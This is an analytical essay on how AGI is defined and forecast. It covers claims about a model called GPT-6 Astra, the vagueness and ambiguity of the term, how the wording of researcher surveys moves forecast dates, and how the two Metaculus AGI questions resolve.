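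Astra's published results cover a much narrower range of abilities. They include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which tests research-level mathematics, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands. These percentages don't show which ability is closest to a human's, because the tests differ in difficulty and the figures don't include human scores. The AGI Society has no Turing test or Lovelace Test evidence from Astra itself, so it cites evidence from earlier GPT models. It adds that nobody has directly tested Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

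Missing tests are weak evidence that Astra is not AGI. For example, nobody has tested whether it can make coffee, but most definitions of AGI would not require that. Missing tests are still a problem for anyone who says that a particular model is AGI, because a claim about general ability needs evidence from many areas.

OpenAI says that an unreleased, more capable model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra only formalised and checked it. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting Astra with everything that OpenAI's systems can do together. This warning applies to Huang, who named a specific model, but less to the charter, which uses the plural "systems".

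At the start of 2026, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had proposed a more direct way to settle such claims. In his Turing-AGI test, the candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, has a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and a video-calling program. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human.

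This improves on Turing's original test, in which a program can do well by making typing errors and changing the subject. It also improves on published tests, because developers can't train a system for a job that the judge hasn't chosen yet. The candidate has to learn during the test. The judge only checks whether the whole system does the job, so nobody has to decide whether the model or its harness deserves the credit.

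Passing one trial would still be weak evidence of generality. If a system could do 90% of the jobs that judges might choose, five judges choosing independently would have a 59% chance of all picking jobs it can do. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 29 judges, each supervising several days of work. A trial lasting a few days also can't show whether a system would improve over a year in the job, which is where Karpathy and others expect agents to struggle. Even so, a few dozen such trials would be far better evidence than a post on X and would cost very little compared with training a model like Astra.

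### Does AGI have a boundary?

Even a perfect set of test results might not settle whether Astra is AGI. According to Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues accept that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think this matters little because people can still recognise clear cases. For example, a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

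Many ordinary words work this way. A man of 195 centimetres is tall and a man of 150 centimetres isn't, but no exact height separates tall men from the rest. According to supervaluationism, one philosophical account of such words, a man is definitely tall if he is tall under every reasonable cut-off. If he is tall under some reasonable cut-offs and not under others, he is a borderline case, and "he is tall" is neither true nor false.

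On this approach, Astra looks like a borderline case of AGI. It seems to meet the standard in the Nature comment, which argued that earlier models already did. ARC Prize's definition, which covers any skill that people can learn, is stricter. The foundation does not claim that Astra meets it, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet, The Next Web reports. If Astra falls short of it, the claim that "AGI has arrived" is neither true nor false until someone picks a definition. Brockman's remark about "most people's AGI threshold" is easier to defend, because it concerns how many people's thresholds a system has passed, which researchers could check with a survey.

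In their comment, Chen and colleagues call their conclusion "straightforward", but if the line between systems with and without general intelligence is blurred, that word is justified only for systems far from that line. Experts argue about whether language models have general intelligence, as they don't about humans or calculators. Chen and colleagues say this is partly because people find it hard to give up the idea that humans are uniquely intelligent. That may be true of some critics, but it can't explain the disagreement of people who simply want AGI to include continual learning or autonomy.

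The comparison with height only goes so far. Height is a single scale, so a man who is tall by a strict cut-off is also tall by a more lenient one. Definitions of AGI concern different abilities, and a system can meet one definition without meeting another. It might learn new games as efficiently as people do and still be unable to hold a job. A system that can do most office work after years of specialised training might be unable to do anything new. "AGI" is therefore ambiguous as well as vague, and more precise tests can fix only the vagueness.

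In *AGI is Here*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant tries to avoid both problems with a strict rule. The participant argues that the term exists only as a contrast to narrow AI, which can do some things as well as a human but not others, so AGI can't have exceptions. This gives the term a clear boundary, but one odd failure would be enough to disqualify a system. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applied a similar test to Astra, telling Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but an eight-year-old can also do trivial things that many professors can't, such as a cartwheel or the latest playground game.

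### A clear destination from far away

80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* introduces Irving as the chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution. He has compared AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, which has no exact edge. Someone who sets out from New York can say "I'm driving to the Bay Area", and others will know which way to go and roughly how long it will take. Once the driver is among the suburbs, "Are we there yet?" no longer has a clear answer, and the driver needs an address.

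The participant in *AGI is Here* makes a similar argument about a house on the other side of a city. From far away, treating a large thing as a single point is a useful approximation.

The comparison also explains why the ambiguity once did little harm. San Francisco and San Jose are almost 70 kilometres apart, but from New York their directions differ by less than one degree. A driver halfway between San Francisco and San Jose would have to go in opposite directions to reach them. In 2005, an AI that could do most paid work and an AI that could learn any new skill were both so far off that a researcher could work towards either in much the same way. By 2026 the two goals called for different work. A company that wants the first might give an agent better tools and more practice at common office tasks, while one that wants the second might work on continual learning.

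Irving's comparison therefore supports the word's past use better than its current use. It also assumes that there is a region to reach. If generality improves at different speeds in different directions, a developer could pass through some parts of the region years before others, with no period when most people would agree that AGI had arrived.

### Should people stop using the term?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AGI is not a milestone. The first atomic explosion was unmistakable and its importance was immediately obvious. They argue that no comparable event will mark the first AGI, because AI affects the economy only as businesses find uses for it and reorganise their work, which takes years or decades however capable the model is. They also argue that crossing a threshold of ability does not make a system suddenly dangerous, since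 the danger depends largely on what power people give it. On this view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no particular reason to act.

The events of September 2026 fit this argument well. Brockman's and Huang's declarations ended no contract and brought no law into force. Many people needed to know what Astra could do, but they could not learn this from the word "AGI". An employer, for example, wanted to know whether Astra could do the accounts without supervision, and a security team wanted to know whether it could break into a network.

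The argument is weaker for capabilities that matter before they are widely used, such as hacking or speeding up an AI company's own research. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that this is a reason to watch for those specific abilities, since a system could have either one without being generally capable.

Others object to the term's effect on research and public debate. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urged researchers in 2025 to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal, partly because sharing the word makes them seem to agree on what they are trying to build when they do not. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, describes how companies such as OpenAI took up the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that no definition of AGI is stable enough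 to judge Astra against.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to agree with some of this. Before the launch he called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", but also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Walsh accepted the description but said the term was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which he thinks needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money.

Dropping the term "AGI" would not necessarily make the discussion clearer. Altman said that people at OpenAI would rather talk about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", but anyone using that phrase would also have to specify which tasks and which humans it refers to. Continuous progress with no defined milestones is even harder to check than a threshold. If companies only replaced "AGI" with "superintelligence", the arguments of September 2026 would soon start again.

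It would help more if anyone who claims that AGI has arrived, or gives a date for it, also had to say what would prove them wrong. People could still use the term loosely for the general direction of research, as Irving's driver does. By this rule, Huang's March statement was better than the one in September, because a doubter could at least ask for evidence of the billion-dollar company.

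## How surveys word the question, and what the wording does to the date

Many of the dates people quote for AGI come from surveys of AI researchers, although the best-known surveys do not use the term. Their organisers describe a level of ability and ask when machines will reach it. Some also give different wordings to randomly chosen groups, which shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

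Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the most widely quoted survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 edition, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before.

### Tasks and occupations

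Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at everything, and they described this in two ways:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation meets this condition "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

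Both questions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". If someone could build a machine that drives trucks better and more cheaply than people, truck driving counts as automatable even if no haulage company has bought one.

The survey randomly assigned each researcher a question about either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL). The HLMI question produced 1,714 usable forecasts and the FAOL question 774. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

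Those dates are often called medians, but neither is the middle researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which can be much later than the middle answer. Suppose six of ten researchers give a 50% chance by 2040 and an 83% chance by 2075, while the other four think it will never happen. The middle answer is 2040, but the average that year is only 30%, because the four sceptics each count as 0%, and it doesn't reach 50% until 2075. Some real respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. If more people gave such answers about occupations than about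 tasks, that would explain part of the gap between the two dates.

The researchers' answers put full automation of labor (FAOL) 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). There should hardly be a gap, because occupations consist of tasks. A nurse, for example, gives injections, updates records, reassures patients and decides whom to see first. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and the same goes for every other job. HLMI therefore implies FAOL, and the chance of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. If anything, FAOL should come first, since some tasks are not part of anyone's job.

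thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected people to have AI that can do everything better than they can and then sit on it for several generations. Probably none of them did. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to defend both dates. But the two averages cannot both be good forecasts.

### Why the dates are 69 years apart

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because it was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause but list several possibilities.

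Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Researchers who feared a world war or a ban on AI could have allowed for it in their FAOL forecasts, but their fear would have to be extreme to explain the gap. The HLMI forecast was 10% for 2027 and 50% for 2047, so it was probably around 30% for 2037, compared with 10% for FAOL. For disruption alone to reduce 30% to 10%, researchers would have to think there was about a two-thirds chance that a disaster would stop progress before 2037.

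Physical work seems unlikely to explain why researchers don't expect FAOL until the 22nd century. They may picture it when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", since a "task" in their field is often something like labelling images. But other respondents in the same survey expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, or by 2040, which suggests that researchers expect robots to do this kind of physical work before HLMI arrives.

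Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody works, and deploying a technology can take decades longer than inventing it. This probably explains some of the gap. But both questions gave the same instruction, so the phrase would have to be very misleading to make such a large difference.

The explanation I would put most weight on is the order of the questions, though nobody has shown that it is right. Hmm.

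Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Their most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. A researcher who has just named a job that is very hard to automate, perhaps their own, will naturally give a late date for automating all jobs. The HLMI question came without these steps, so respondents could leave "every task" vague. An experiment would test this explanation by asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task first and measuring whether their date moves by decades.

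The dates are consistent with full automation of labor (FAOL) seeming harder overall than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The forecasts for a 10% chance were ten years apart, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, while those for a 50% chance were 69 years apart, 2047 and 2116. Counted from 2023, FAOL was 3.5 times as far away as HLMI at 10% (14 years against 4) and 3.9 times as far away at 50% (93 years against 24). A fixed delay, such as ten years to build robots once the software is ready, would have produced a similar gap in years at both points.

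It is tempting to dismiss 2116 as the mistake and keep 2047. But the HLMI date also conflicts with other answers. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That is one task, so it can't become feasible three years after every task has. The conflict is small, and only about 250 people estimated each task, but it suggests that some of the HLMI group did not think through what "every" includes. (The estimate for mathematics may itself have been much too late, if OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem survives independent checking.)

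In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions, giving tasks and occupations equal weight and using the median expert's forecast instead of the averaged curve. That forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073. This is a fair summary for someone with no reason to prefer either wording, but pooling hides the most important finding, which is that the two groups gave very different answers. Someone who mainly wants to know when the capability will exist has some reason to lean towards the HLMI answers, since obstacles other than ability are more likely to have influenced the FAOL answers.

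### Asking for years or for probabilities

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They asked half the respondents how many years it would take until the chance of HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent forecaster would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

The group that gave years put the 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, while the group that gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Earlier AI Impacts surveys also got earlier dates from people who gave years. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally to get the headline date of 2047.

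One possible reason is that people are more comfortable giving moderate answers. Someone asked to name a year for a 50% chance may choose one within their own career, such as 2040. If asked instead for the chance within 20 years, by 2043, the same person may say 30% because 50% sounds too bold. These answers contradict each other, since a 50% chance by 2040 means at least a 50% chance by 2043. Each person saw only one form of the question, so the survey can't show whether anyone would contradict themselves this way.

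The form of a question can matter far more when the event is very unlikely. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. The graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the form of the question, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other rare events.

The two forms of the question give HLMI dates 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13 years by which the combined date moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wording doesn't explain that move, because both surveys combined the same two forms in the same way. Even the group that gave the later date in 2023 expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with the combined 37 years in 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' expectations have changed than of when HLMI will arrive.

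### Stricter wording does not always mean a later date

Two older surveys suggest that respondents often don't weigh each condition in a definition. If they did, removing some conditions should make their forecast dates earlier.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey, answered by 352 researchers, in which the average forecast gave human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. A late 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), defined HLMI more loosely, as machines that can do "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently". They need not be better or cheaper than people, and they may fail at a few tasks. Yet the 50% date was 2060, only a year earlier.

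The surveys were three years apart and some of the respondents were new, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording. Still, removing three substantial conditions made almost no difference to the date, while the change from HLMI to FAOL, which replaced "tasks" with "occupations" and altered the surrounding questions, made a difference of several decades. Researchers seem to respond more to the general idea a question suggests than to its exact terms.

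Surveys have used the abbreviation HLMI for two different definitions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) used it for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. (The date is that of the online version; the survey ran in 2012 and 2013.) Respondents' median date for a 50% chance of such a machine was between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts uses HLMI for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a machine that meets the first definition could still be far from meeting this one. RAND's forecasting report mixes the two. A reader who attaches AI Impacts' date of 2047 to the weaker definition will think that researchers expect such machines later than they probably do.

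A poll from October 2026 used a much easier standard. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. AGI already existed according to 22.3%, while 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or expected it by 2031.

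Hardly anyone could say that HLMI already exists, because its definition covers every task, including plumbing and surgery. A definition that requires only "a wide range" of intellectual tasks is much easier to consider already met. But the poll also took place almost two years after AI Impacts' latest survey, during the arguments about Astra, so the definition alone can't explain the early dates. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the 22.3% could easily be eight points too high or too low.

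### How the dates have moved since 2016

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main findings as 50% chances of HLMI by 2042 and FAOL by 2098.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
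| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows are reasonably comparable because almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to those in the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The FAOL dates for 2016 and 2022 are the least reliable, since they come from about 97 and 202 people, so the 26-year difference between them may mean very little.

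Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, and the wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If human-level AI had stayed the same number of years away, as people sometimes joke it does, the date would have moved eight years later. Most of the change came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers could have learned something important about the technology, or they could have been caught up in the same excitement as everyone else that year. The wait fell further in 2024, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not exclude it.

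The 2024 sample has limits. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts drew its sample. They may have seen systems that outsiders had not, and have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. Both would tend to make their forecast dates earlier.

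The mix of respondents can also affect the date. In the 2023 survey, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents did. A survey that reached more of them would produce an earlier date even if everyone's individual forecast stayed the same.

The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Respondents in December 2024 had not seen the agents of 2025 and 2026, let alone Astra. Newspapers that presented 2042 as a new forecast in autumn 2026 were reporting what researchers thought before most of the evidence in the current debate existed.

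### A panel with a more precise definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) offers more recent answers. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

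- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well professionals performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition settles several of the choices that OpenAI's charter leaves open. It specifies a comparator, a share of tasks and a cost limit. It also fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the standard will not rise as people learn to work with better AI. It does not specify how reliable the system must be, but it is among the most precise definitions that anyone has put to a large group of experts.

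The definition is also demanding because of the words "every" and "90th percentile". Suppose there were 400 such occupations and the system met the standard in 399. It would still not be AGI if the best tenth of hostage negotiators, for example, did better than the system at more than 10% of their work.

Even so, the standard is easier to meet than HLMI in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows some failures within each occupation and lets the machine cost more than a person. The experts' median date was 2050, eight years later than the HLMI date from December 2024, even though one would expect an easier standard to give an earlier date and the panel had seen more than a year of further progress. The two groups were made up of different people, and the institute's question has two features that complicate the comparison.

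The wording can make the date depend on what the panel itself decides. One institute asked its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. This avoids having to test an AI system in hundreds of occupations, since panelists can weigh whatever evidence there is. But it also requires them to predict their colleagues' opinions. An expert who is sure that AGI will exist by 2045 might answer 2050 because she expects the others to take five years to accept it. The institute's headline, that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100, omits the condition that most of the panel must agree.

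A footnote describes the same forecast differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This wording replaces the 90th percentile with the very best humans, drops the cost limit and no longer requires success in every occupation.

### Turning 80% and 2050 into one forecast

The other complication is that 2050 is a conditional date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, experts gave a 50% chance that it will do so by 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, but their conditional date was 2047.

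To remove the condition, multiply the two probabilities:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The panel's answers therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so a headline that gives 2050 as the even-odds date is wrong. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80). That is halfway between the experts' conditional estimates of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057.

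| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

This calculation treats the panel as one person who holds all the median views, though there may be no such person. For instance, three experts might give chances of 60%, 80% and 95% that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, they might put the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 90%, 40% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives unconditional chances of 54%, 32% and 47.5%, with a median of 47.5%. The true figure for the panel could differ from 40% by a similar amount in either direction, and calculating it would require the individual answers.

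The forecast puts a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The gap between these dates shows how uncertain the forecast is, though it is easy to misread as a measure of disagreement among experts. The gap would be just as wide if a hundred experts all gave exactly these dates.

Experts may not know how much they disagree. Individual forecasts of HLMI in the 2023 survey varied widely. But when Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "Not much", 46% "A moderate amount" and only 10% "A lot".

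### Large effects without AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how important AI will be by 2040, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

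On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as that of agriculture. Their AGI forecast, however, implies only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists by 2039. The first figure is based on averages and the second on medians, so the exact difference means little. But it makes sense that the first is higher, because a less general system could change society enormously without meeting the panel's definition.

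Forecasts of near-term use are more modest. Portfolio reports that experts on the same panel expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. It adds that the median expert expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question about importance in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. These changes are small given how quickly AI agents improved over those nine months.

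One question, about METR's time horizon, allows an early check on the panel's judgement. The time horizon is the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. That was most of the way from the old record to the experts' forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

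That suggests the experts were too cautious about software, and perhaps about AGI too. The inference about AGI is weak, because their definition also covers lawyers, therapists and head teachers, and fast progress in programming may not carry over to their work. The median superforecaster expects the 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. These forecasts will be easy to score within a few years, unlike the dates for AGI, and the results should help show whose judgement deserves more weight.

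## What has to happen for a forecasting question on AGI to resolve

Anyone can score a forecast about METR's time horizons because METR publishes them. AGI has no official published measure, so a forecasting platform has to define in advance what would count as AGI. Metaculus, a website where people submit forecasts and build up a record of accuracy, does this with two questions, which forecasters often call the weak question and the strong question. Each has four tests and resolves, or closes, once a single system can pass all four.

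| | Weak question: "weakly general AI" | Strong question: "first general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions, which test common sense | An average of at least 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam |
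| Mathematics or programming | A 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages | At least 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming test, with one attempt each |
| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, using a robot and instructions written for people |
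| Who can do the tasks | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

The weak question used to have a more ambitious title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. That version lists the same four tests, so an old forecast of "AGI" and a recent one of "weakly general AI" can refer to almost exactly the same event.

A public demonstration would resolve either question, but so would a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can pass. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the strong question on another forecasting site, can also resolve by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. For the weak question, such a vote only settles disputes. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges recognise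 it much later.

### One system for all four tests

Both questions require a "single unified software system". Otherwise a company could put a chatbot, an exam solver and a game-playing program behind one menu and claim success. A unified system should, for example, be able to explain an exam answer or name the parts of the car while building it.

This condition is hard to apply to modern agents because the criteria don't specify how general each part has to be. Suppose a language model reads the Ferrari's instructions and sends commands such as "fit the left front wheel" to a second model, which moves the robot's arms. If the two models can also assemble a bookcase together, it seems reasonable to call them one system. But if the second model has learned only to build this car, it is the kind of specialised part that the condition excludes.

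### How close systems are to passing the weak question

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, claimed that the Atari game was the only test left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd questions and GPT-4 the SAT. Because these are different models, his list does not show that any one system can pass all three tests, though it would be surprising if the best models of 2026 could not match their predecessors.

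A Winograd question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The lorry could not pass under the bridge because it was too tall", "it" refers to the lorry, but if "tall" becomes "low", "it" refers to the bridge. Mollick's claim about GPT-3 looks too generous. OpenAI reported in 2020 that the model scored just under 90% on the original questions and about 78% on WinoGrande, a larger and harder set that the criteria give as an example. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023. Newer models can probably pass, but developers have mostly stopped publishing scores on these tests.

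The SAT criterion is easier to judge, and current systems meet it in substance, though not formally. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics in 2023, when about 600 would have been enough, and current models can read the questions from images. The older criteria also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders could hardly have checked this, and the 2026 version drops the limit.

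*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 game in which an explorer collects keys, climbs ladders and jumps over rolling skulls. It is hard for reinforcement learning because a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. In 2018 an OpenAI program sometimes found all 24 rooms, so the obstacle is how quickly a system learns. The program needed about two billion frames of play, which at 60 frames a second is more than a year, roughly 90 times the limit.

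Evidence from 2026 on whether AI models can learn new games is mixed. The research group Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times each. The models had the rulebook, and Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes, but their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert's. GPT-6 Astra looks much better at learning games. ARC Prize observed that it turned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 into logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them.

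OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra also finished a puzzle game by itself. The run took 3,336 tool calls, or about one every 26 seconds. A player that slow could not jump over a rolling skull in *Montezuma's Revenge* unless the game paused between moves. The criteria probably allow pauses, since they refer to the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play. Astra could plausibly pass, but there is no well-known demonstration. A success would leave some doubt about what Astra had learned during play, because maps of all 24 rooms have been on the internet for decades.

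For the Turing test, the inventor Hugh Loebner offered his silver prize for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a typed conversation. Nobody won it, and his contest last took place in 2019. Metaculus' administrators interpret the criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can ask different questions once programs have learned to answer the usual ones.

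GPT-4.5's five-minute test in 2025 falls short of this standard. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* pointed out that judges guessing at random would have picked the program as the human only half the time. These judges picked it 73% of the time, which shows that GPT-4.5 imitated people well, but also that the judges did not know what to look for.

The Turing test now seems to be the main obstacle to resolving the weak question. An enthusiast could test an AI on the Atari game at home, as one did with *Portal*, but a credible Turing test needs organisers, skilled judges and people willing to compete against the machine.

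### How close systems are to passing the strong question

MMLU is no longer an obstacle. OpenAI reported a score of about 92% for its model o1 in 2024. An earlier version of the criterion, which Manifold's copy preserves, also required at least 75% in every subject. That may have been impossible in virology, because correct answers could be marked wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the version on Metaculus in March 2026 required only the 90% average.

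In APPS, a program counts as correct only if it passes all of a problem's test cases. The best model in the original 2021 paper solved fewer than 1% of the interview-level problems. In 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 of the much harder problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. Current models should be able to meet the criterion if the test cases are sound. But if more than a tenth of the problems have test cases that reject correct programs, no system can score 90% without cheating. Developers also no longer have much reason to run the test.

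No AI appears to have taken a Turing test that meets the strong question's standard. Judges have two hours and can send pictures and recordings as well as text. They are supposed to ask questions that favour people, so they might ask both candidates to sing a song from their childhood and explain why they remember it. To pass as human, the AI must not answer too quickly, show too much knowledge or refuse a request as if following a company's safety policy. A single success is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed.

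The model car is the criterion that current systems most clearly fail. A robot would have to find small parts, orient them and fasten them without breaking anything, following instructions written for hobbyists. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots that could fold cardboard boxes and make espresso for hours, after practising those particular jobs. There seems to be no public demonstration of a robot building anything as intricate as the Ferrari from written instructions. Here too one success would be enough, so a company could film 50 attempts and publish only the one that worked.

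The car task is probably the reason the forecast date for strong AGI isn't earlier. The two written tests no longer look difficult, and a developer that wanted to pass the Turing test could start training a model for it now.

### How the medians have moved

On August 31, 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 19, 2027. The October 2025 figure for the strong question comes from the weak question's page (Anthony, 2020), the March 2026 figure from Longterm Wiki, and the June and autumn figures from Metaculus. The brackets give the middle half of the forecast, with a 25% chance by the earlier date and a 75% chance by the later one.

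| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
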